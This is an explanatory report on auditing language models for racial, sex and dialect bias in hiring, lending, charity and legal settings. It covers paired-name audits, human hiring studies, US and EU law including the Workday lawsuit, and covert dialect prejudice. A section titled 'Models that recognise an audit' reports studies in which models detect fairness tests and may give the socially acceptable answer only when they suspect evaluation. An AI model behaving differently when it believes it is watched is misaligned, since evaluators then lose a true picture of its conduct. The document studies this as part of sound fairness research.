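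Signs of race also carry other information. Names suggest social class as well as race, as Morla and colleagues confirmed in a separate check, and dialect changes the wording of the question. OLMo 2, one of the three models, never inferred that someone writing in African American English was Black, yet the dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two models. Getting worse advice because of how they write harms people whether or not the model infers their race. An audit that swaps names would miss the effect of dialect, so researchers who study dialect use matched guise tests, where the same message appears in two varieties of English. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signs that occur in real conversations and reporting the result for each.

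### Lukk's study of charitable aid

Audits have found bias both for and against women and minorities, sometimes in the same model. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models chose women more often when comparing a man's résumé with a woman's, but judged men and women about equally when they saw one résumé at a time. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) examined whether the question's format could explain such conflicts.

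Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide. Lukk then combined the appeals with names that suggested four racial groups and two sexes, which gave 600 requests. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among several.

When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below white ones. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places below, though this could have been chance, and Black claimants showed no detectable difference. The direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and all the racial differences were small. The reason for someone's need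 mattered much more. People whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it.

The way Lukk presented the appeals also affected how the models divided the money. In the obvious version, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In the disguised version, each name came with a different story, and every group got every story equally often. The models then divided the money equally in just 2% of cases where race varied, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of this rise may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, which gives a figure above zero even when there is no bias.

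Lukk suggests that the models recognised the obvious version as a test and gave the socially acceptable answer. Lukk adds that they may instead have seen similar bias tests in training, or may have divided the money equally because that is the right answer when only the names differ. Lukk acknowledges that names are a weak sign of race, that one person wrote all the stories, and that nobody had asked people to divide money among the same claimants for comparison.

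### A test in hiring, lending and medicine

Language models will decide few people's charitable appeals, so it matters whether the reversal also occurs in other settings. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran looked for it in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

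The researchers took twelve invented applications in each field from AgentFairBench and paired each with the 40 names that Lukk had used. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. In the disguised rankings, the four applications differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and list position.

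Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. In each field and each format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these tests would look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points.

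An audit can also find no bias because it is too weak to detect it. To check for this, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tried to measure them. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They measured disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error that included zero. The method could therefore reliably detect a moderate bias, but not one as small as those Lukk had reported.

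Equivalence tests provide better evidence because they can show whether the data rule out a gap of a given size, not just whether the gap differs from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran took their limits from Lukk's results: 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in a ranking. They ruled out a rating gap above 0.084 points and a ranking gap above 0.052 places between Black and white job applicants. They disclose that the ranking result required 3,000 extra requests, which they decided to add after seeing their first estimate. The rankings in lending and triage were less precise, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could still exist there.

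They also ran Lukk's own appeals through the five models. As in Lukk's results, Black claimants received higher ratings and Asian claimants lower rankings, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Something about the charitable appeals may therefore produce the reversal, though the test doesn't show what.

The ratings raise some doubt about the finding of no bias. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, roughly half of Lukk's figure, and Black loan applicants scored 0.045 points higher. Either result would have been statistically significant as a single test, but neither was after correction for 36 tests. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage in these results. That seems fair, since four of the five models rated Black job applicants higher, but a difference of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale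 would rarely change a decision.

Being listed first appeared to affect rankings at least as much as race did. In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest gap by race or sex, although the margin of error is too wide to say which is larger. A letting agency could reduce the problem by ranking its enquiries several times, shuffling them each time.

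Vohra and Ravikiran also report a mistake of their own. When they reworded the instructions for rating job applicants, Black names averaged 3.01 and white names 3.43, which looked like strong bias. But their schedule had put the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording disappeared.

Some other tests of bias depend more on how the questions are presented. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about social groups. They changed only the layout of the options and whether the model explained itself before or after answering, which reversed the direction of some bias scores and reordered the models. These changes typically accounted for 55% to 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure.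 The rest came from repeating the same questions, so the changes mattered more than chance, but the percentages don't compare their effect with that of real bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran's conclusions cover five models and twelve applications per field, with names as the only sign of race. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, though many organisations leave it on. They also allowed ties, whereas the earlier ranking audits forced models to put everyone in order. If forcing an order causes the reversal, they would not have found it.

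### Models that recognise an audit

Models can often detect when someone is testing them. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models identified every obvious audit as a test of fairness. When answering in their own words, they did so 89% of the time.

In the disguised audits, the models' answers depended on how the question was asked. When given the list of purposes, the models called 70% of the disguised rankings fairness tests, but they also said this of 74% of similar rankings that had no racial contrast. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised rankings, so the list had probably suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *EvalDetectBench* that questions testing whether models recognise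 evaluations could work well on one model but do little better than guessing on another.

Recognising an audit doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave tied ranks every time the applications differed only in the name, but also every time they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties weren't a special response to race. However, the models described the hobby and neighbourhood comparisons as bias tests just as often as the name comparisons, so the experiment can't show whether the ties came from recognising a test or from sensibly treating otherwise identical applications alike.

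Other research is divided on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers added a note telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and the bias they were measuring fell sharply. But that bias came from the models' own values and had nothing to do with applicants' race. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Until this is settled, disguised audits are safer, because a tie between identical applications reveals no preference either way.

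### From the audit to the applicant

No paired audit shows how a system in use treats real applicants. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models without the document searches, safety filters and checks on orders that a hospital would probably add. Tonneau and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 may behave differently in a finished product than it did when they queried it directly. The wording of an employer's job advert can also affect the results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-white candidates when an advert used inclusive language and penalised them when it stressed cultural fit.

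A person also usually reads the output. A letting agent may follow the chatbot's ranking, overrule it, or trust it more when it agrees with the agent's own prejudices. To find out which happens, someone would have to compare the chatbot's rankings with records of the agent's calls and the eventual lettings. Those records would be harder to interpret than an audit, because real applicants differ in income, references and much else.

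They could, however, reveal unfairness that a paired audit can't detect, such as an income requirement that rules out more Black applicants than white ones. The two applicants in a pair always have the same income, so they either both meet the requirement or both fail it.

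## Hiring decisions and the law

Employers treated applicants unequally long before they had language models, and economists have measured by how much in an experiment. Researchers have since run almost the same experiment on the models, so employers and models can be roughly compared.

### What employers do without a language model

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago under white-sounding or Black-sounding names. According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they sent about 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 newspaper adverts between July 2001 and May 2002. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports one callback for about every 10 résumés with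 white-sounding names and one for about every 15 with Black-sounding names. A stronger résumé also raised the callback rate more for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest modern version for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the rate for Black names. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

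The discrimination was also concentrated, with the worst fifth of companies accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified with high confidence 23 companies that discriminated against Black names. An applicant whom one of those companies turns away can still apply to a fairer one, but fairer companies would be harder to find if many used the same biased model. Centralised hiring isn't necessarily worse, though. Companies whose callbacks came from the same few telephone numbers had much smaller racial gaps than the others.

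### Fourteen models in the same experiment

The best-known early audit of language models found bias in the same direction as the human studies. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested models that turn résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and rank the résumés by how closely they match. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that they found white-associated names were favored in 85% of comparisons and Black men did worst. Those models were older and did a different job from today's chatbots, and newer results look quite different.

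Gao and colleagues copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could, using 6,007 real entry-level adverts. Thirteen of the fourteen models judged 48,048 pairs that differed in sex, as well as the 24,024 pairs that differed in race. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women. An asterisk marks a gap whose margin of error includes zero.

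| Model | Year | Answered "yes" in the race test | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss 120B | 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
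| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

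GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured white names and the only one that clearly favoured men. Nine of the thirteen newer models favoured Black names, although the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were not statistically significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. The other four showed no detectable racial gap. Ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex favoured women.

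Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence about the newer generation is strong, since it comes from eight developers and hundreds of thousands of pairs, but the evidence about the older generation comes from only one model. Other tests of models from that period don't fit well with a reversal. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found no detectable bias by race or sex, though its résumés also differed in experience and skills, which makes the effect of race hard to isolate.

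*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that models in 2023 generally preferred men. The researchers gave 120 real résumés to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that time, changing only the name or the pronouns. Almost all the results favoured women, who were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

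Gerszberg and colleagues also asked the models what salary to offer. Every model except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested lower salaries for women on average, though the gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries. An employer that audited only the interview decisions would have concluded that these models favoured women and missed the lower salary offers.

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training made the newer models lean towards Black names. This fits the finding by Wang, Shen and Thaler that post-training greatly enlarged a preference for Black candidates. But Gao and colleagues compared finished products, which differ in many ways besides post-training. Two Meta models released within months of each other had racial gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points.

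The conditions were also narrower than those in a real company. Gao and colleagues required one-word answers, switched off step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini, set the temperature to zero, and tested no models released after April 2026. They gave the models no details about company culture or hiring policy, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding such details could create gaps of up to 12%. An employer therefore can't infer its own model's bias from the table.

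### Comparing the models with people

GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. (Gao and colleagues compare it with 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers.) But employers contacted 24% of applicants, while GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91%, so Black names reduced an applicant's chances by about 9% with employers and about 2% with the model.

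GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected roughly 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so Black applicants were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. The disparity looks smaller when measured by acceptances, so a gap in percentage points should be reported with the overall acceptance rate.

All fourteen models had smaller racial gaps than the employers did, measured by the proportional loss to the group that did worse. The largest gap was in Llama 3.1 8B, which reduced white applicants' chances by about 7%. For sex, the employers showed no significant average gap, but Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women, which reduced men's chances by roughly a fifth.

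These figures don't show that replacing recruiters with a model would make hiring fairer. Kline and colleagues measured the outcome of whole hiring processes, including any software the companies used, while Gao and colleagues measured one artificial step. A direct comparison would require giving the same applications to a company's recruiters and its model.

### When the gap favours Black applicants

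Gao and colleagues think a hiring model that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. *Linguistic Triggers* calls a preference for non-white candidates "prosocial overcorrection", but adds that scholars of fairness dispute whether such a preference is a bias or a corrective.

A language model's preference for Black applicants, triggered by their names, is a poor way to correct for discrimination. There is a reasonable argument for it, since many large employers still contact Black applicants less often than white applicants, and a small advantage at one stage of hiring might offset a disadvantage at another. But the preference helps applicants whether or not they have faced discrimination, and it takes interviews from white applicants who may not have benefited from any. Nobody at the company chose it, and its size depends on which model the company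 uses.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, including discrimination against white applicants and men. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that plaintiffs from a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs.

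### The wording of the advert

A company that uses the same model for every vacancy could still get different biases, because the advert affects the model's answers. *Linguistic Triggers*, by two researchers at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested this on six small models that anyone can download. The researchers wrote 20 pairs of adverts with identical job titles. One advert in each pair used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate of a stated race.

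With the inclusive adverts, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and white candidates 7.16. With the cultural-fit adverts, the averages fell to 6.25 and 6.16, so Black candidates lost more than twice as many points as white candidates and almost all of their lead. In Mistral, however, the cultural-fit adverts left non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones. Gemma 3 had the largest preference for non-white candidates, scoring them up to 2.03 points higher than white ones when the advert was inclusive.

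The researchers ran a similar test for sex, using 40 adverts. Women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85 when the adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", compared with 7.53 and 7.11 when they used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The difference for women remained when the researchers hid the job titles, but disappeared when they showed only the titles. An employer could therefore change the result by rewriting the description, without changing the job.

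The size of these effects probably won't carry over to real hiring. The candidate descriptions gave a race or sex but no education, work history or skills, so the models had little else to judge. The models were also recommending jobs to people, as a job site does, rather than choosing among applicants. Still, the result makes it hard to describe any model as simply biased for or against a group. The researchers recommend testing each advert before publication with the model that will use it.

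### Recruiters who follow the model's advice

Human review, which companies often cite in response to concerns about bias, helps only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the model. Wilson and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking 528 people to screen résumés with advice from simulated models that preferred certain races. According to the summary in *Linguistic Triggers*, people followed the advice up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

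The 90% figure is the highest rate in the experiment, so it doesn't describe what a typical recruiter does. People may also be less careful in a study than when choosing a future colleague. But professional recruiters may have hundreds of applications and little time, which gives them reason to follow a ranking.

In a survey by the CV-writing company MyPerfectResume, 73% of employers said they used AI in hiring decisions, and half said their tools automatically rejected up to 50% of applications before anyone reviewed them. Sellers (2026) reports these figures in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. "Up to 50%" could mean very few, so the survey gives a better idea of how common automatic rejection is among employers than of how many applicants it affects.

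### Two kinds of discrimination in American law

American law distinguishes between treating people differently because of their race and using a rule that hits one race harder than another.

**Disparate treatment** occurs when a person's race, sex or another protected trait influences the employer's decision. As Kline and colleagues explain, the employer's reason doesn't matter. A manager who dislikes Black applicants and a manager who believes they are less productive on average both break the law if they act on those views. A paired audit tests for this kind of discrimination.

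Kline and colleagues think audit results might not be enough to win a court case, though they could help to build one or help a regulator decide where to investigate. Motive is also harder to prove when an employer uses a language model, because the employer may not know that names affect its software. Courts can sometimes infer a motive from a difference in treatment, but they developed that approach for decisions by people.

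A hiring practice has a **disparate impact** when it seems neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever the employer's motive. Under the test that the federal court in California uses, the applicant must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A model that never sees an applicant's race can still have a disparate impact, for example if it marks applicants down for employment gaps that are more common in one group.

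The "four-fifths rule", which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, is a rule of thumb for quickly spotting disparities in selection rates. Suppose a model advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 110 of 500 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the ratio is 22 / 30 ≈ 0.73. Because this is below 0.80, it counts as initial evidence of disparate impact, and the employer should be ready to justify its screening.

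By the same calculation, the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study fail. They called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with white names, a ratio of 0.67. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap in the newer study but passes easily, with a ratio of about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women gives a ratio of about 0.79, which narrowly fails.

A model can let names influence thousands of decisions and still pass the four-fifths rule. The result also depends on how selective the employer is. A three-point gap passes when the model accepts 42% of applicants, but at a 10% acceptance rate the same gap would give a ratio of about 0.74, which fails. The rule is a reasonable first check on real selection rates, but it can't replace a paired audit.

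In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order didn't repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched of these lawsuits began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday. Workday supplies software that employers use to receive and screen applications. Since 2017, Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday and been rejected for all of them. According to the trade publication HR Dive, many rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so Mobley inferred that they were automatic.

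*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes two of Workday's tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job advert and the application and grades how well they match, for example as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that the other tool learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. Workday replied that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI. Some of Mobley's rejections date from years before ChatGPT, so the case is about automated screening in general. It matters for language models mainly because it bears on who can be held responsible.

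Workday says that its customers control their own hiring, but the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' "agent". The law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In the 2025 order, Judge Rita Lin added that software can participate in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. That seems right if recruiters follow a model's advice as often as Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests.

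The order also let Mobley invite other people to join the age claim. The group covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Workday suggested that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, and Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Sellers reports from court filings that Workday's software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period. Many of those rejections may have been justified, and one person can account for hundreds of them. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that thousands of people had joined by April 2026.

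Most of the rulings in 2026 were about which claims could continue. On a motion to dismiss, the court decides whether the plaintiffs would have a case if everything they alleged were true, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. On 6 March, Lin held that the federal law on age discrimination lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims.

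On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, including those by people who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin also allowed a claim that the software treats signs of medical leave or treatment as evidence of poor health. A claim of bias against Asian Americans failed because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Mobley's claim of bias against Black applicants remains in the case.

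In early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. The judge found that an appeal at that stage wouldn't bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Another ruling may make that question harder to answer. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. But on 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. As the same three lawyers explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results in their work. The plaintiffs must find other evidence of a disparity, and the public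 can't check what Workday's tests found.

Sellers quotes a lawyer who warns that federal regulators hold employers liable for a supplier's mistakes, even if the supplier advertises its tool as free of bias.

### New York's audits and Europe's duties

New York City instead requires employers to publish test results. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent audit from the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

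The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths calculation. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, though it might then be sued under other laws. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, two of the traits at issue in *Mobley*.

Combining results across types of job can also hide discrimination, because opposite biases cancel out, as they can in a paired audit. Suppose a tool advances 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants for office jobs, and reverses those rates for warehouse jobs. If equal numbers of each group apply for each type of job, both groups have an overall rate of 30%, and the ratio between them is 1.0. Separate figures for each type of job would reveal the disparity. Sellers cites Stanford research finding that a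 tool can pass an audit overall while systematically screening people out by race.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI for recruitment as "high risk" and regulates it before employers use it. Developers must assess and manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers' duties include assigning competent people to supervise the system and telling applicants about its use.

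The experiment with 528 participants casts the most doubt on the duty of human oversight. A supervisor who sees one ranking at a time can't tell whether the model would have ranked the same person higher under another name. To notice that, the supervisor would need the results of paired tests or the selection rates for each group. To act on it, they would need the authority to stop using the model.

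The Act as passed in 2024 set the recruitment duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date applies to them.

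## Judgements based on dialect and accent

Employers and letting agencies can delete names before a language model reads applications, but they can't easily hide how applicants write or speak. In the hiring audits, most newer models treated applicants with Black-sounding names the same as those with white-sounding names, or slightly better. When researchers signal race through dialect instead, the results are much worse for Black people.

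**Overt bias** appears when a request names a group, for example by stating that an applicant is Black, while **covert bias** appears when the request only implies the group, for example through dialect. Most of the research concerns African American English, which uses the "habitual be" to mark something that happens regularly. "She be running" means that she usually runs or runs all the time, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*.

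People also judge each other by dialect, and much of the evidence comes from housing. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* describes tests by the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American campaign group, in which people telephoned landlords to arrange viewings. Landlords turned away minority callers far more often than white callers. In the late 1990s, researchers telephoned landlords using three varieties of English, and sociologists later ran similar tests. The computer scientist Chowdhury Abdullah explains in an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that landlords offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information, often before asking about income or credit history.

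### The matched guise technique

Linguists have studied judgements based on dialect and accent since the 1960s with the **matched guise technique**. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker's traits, such as intelligence or honesty. In the strictest version, the same person secretly makes both recordings, so a difference in the ratings can't come from a difference between two people's voices. The linguist Sharese King used the idea to study alibis. Listeners found a Black speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker gave the alibi in African American English instead of Standard American English.

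King then worked with three computer scientists to adapt the technique to language models. Their study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standard American English. One tweet about bad dreams included the words "they be feelin too real", which became "they feel too real". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave each possible next word.

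For a trait x and n pairs of tweets, the score is:

score(x) = (1/n) × the sum, over all pairs, of ln [P(x after the African American English version) / P(x after the Standard American English version)]

Suppose there are only three pairs and the trait is "lazy". (The numbers are invented.) A model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the first tweet in African American English and 0.2% after its translation. The probabilities are 0.3% and 0.24% for the second pair, and 0.18% and 0.2% for the third. The score is then:

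(ln 2 + ln 1.25 + ln 0.9) / 3 = (0.69 + 0.22 − 0.11) / 3 ≈ 0.27

A positive score means that the model associates the word more strongly with African American English. The typical ratio is e^0.27, or about 1.31, so "lazy" is about 31% more probable after tweets in that dialect. Because the score uses ratios, it doesn't depend on how common the word is. A model that gave "kind" the same high probability after every tweet would score zero for that word.

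The example also shows why ordinary tests can miss this bias. The model never gives "lazy" a probability above 0.4%, so it would hardly ever write the word, whatever the dialect. In Smith's interview, Abdullah makes the same point about covert bias. A high score also isn't enough to show harm, because a small change in a word's probability may never affect a decision.

### Overt praise and covert stereotypes

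Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models that are now old: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten of the twelve were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which date from 2019 and 2020. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had post-training based on human ratings, and the GPT-4 version dated from June 2023.

The researchers compared the models with surveys of Americans from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. Participants chose from a list the five adjectives that they thought best described a group. The table gives the top five adjectives from the 1933 and 2012 surveys and from GPT-4.

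| Who or what made the judgement | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans in 1933, about Black Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans in 2012, about Black Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, when the request mentioned Black people | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, when the request contained African American English | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

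GPT-3.5 showed the same contrast. Its top words were all positive when the request named Black people and all negative when it contained the dialect. In the four models whose whole lists the researchers could compare, the covert stereotypes were closest to those of 1933.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because researchers asked people openly in surveys what they thought of a named group, while the models responded to tweets that mentioned no group. A closer comparison would give people the same tweets and ask them to choose adjectives for the writers.

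The contrast within each model is more convincing, because the adjectives were the same in both tests. To see whether post-training caused it, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, using people's ratings of each adjective from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for the overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to conceal their racism. The results come from a single pair of models, and they support the simpler description that post-training improved the model's associations with the words "Black people" and left its associations with the dialect roughly unchanged.

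Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but showed stronger covert stereotypes about its speakers. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Hofmann suggests that developers hadn't tested their models for covert racism because they hadn't known about it. Developers' filters had also removed much of the dialect from the training text, and the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested handled it unreliably.

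### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

Hofmann and colleagues next asked the models for hypothetical decisions. They first measured how strongly the models associated each of 84 occupations with African American English. The association was strongest for jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and for jobs in music and entertainment. It was weakest for jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Across the models, occupations more strongly associated with the dialect tended to be less prestigious, though the association accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

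This result depends mainly on the oldest models. In GPT-3.5, the link with prestige was weak and not statistically significant, partly because the model associated the dialect so strongly with entertainment. The researchers couldn't run the analysis on GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities they needed.

The results for criminal trials replicate better in the newer models. In one test, a model had to acquit or convict a defendant of an unspecified crime, with a tweet by the defendant as the only evidence. In another, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the model had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. The researchers also asked the models whether the writer had a high or low IQ. The table shows the percentage of unfavourable decisions, with African American English first and Standard American English second.

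| Decision | All models tested | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 68.7 / 62.1 | 52.5 / 34.5 | 49.8 / 35.3 |
| Sentence to death | 27.7 / 22.8 | 41.0 / 30.2 | 10.5 / 6.2 |
| Low IQ | 67.0 / 60.3 | 36.7 / 16.1 | 94.5 / 83.0 |

The percentages are useful for comparing the two dialects, but they don't show how often a model would choose each outcome if asked. Hofmann and colleagues adjusted for the probability that the model gave each outcome without a tweet. If a model gave "death" a probability of 20% without a tweet and 25% with one, this would count as a death sentence, even though "life" was still three times as probable.

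The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so a model had no good reason to convict the writers of one version more often than the other. No court would decide a case this way, and the researchers oppose using models for such decisions. Two of the smaller models were exceptions to the pattern, giving more death sentences to writers of Standard American English.

Hofmann and colleagues give a more realistic example of the danger. Some employers use software to analyse applicants' social media posts, and a language model used for this would process the same kind of text that triggered these stereotypes.

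### Comparing two writers side by side

The original experiment gave the models one tweet at a time. A letting agency's chatbot that ranks forty enquiries has to compare them, which may make dialect matter more. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, all post-trained.

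The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, which formed six pairs of opposites such as intelligence and stupidity. The researchers repeated each rating five times and used the most common score. The models gave the Standard American English versions better ratings when shown the tweets separately, and the gap widened when they were shown both versions together. They rated African American English as less intelligent, less polite, less articulate and more aggressive.

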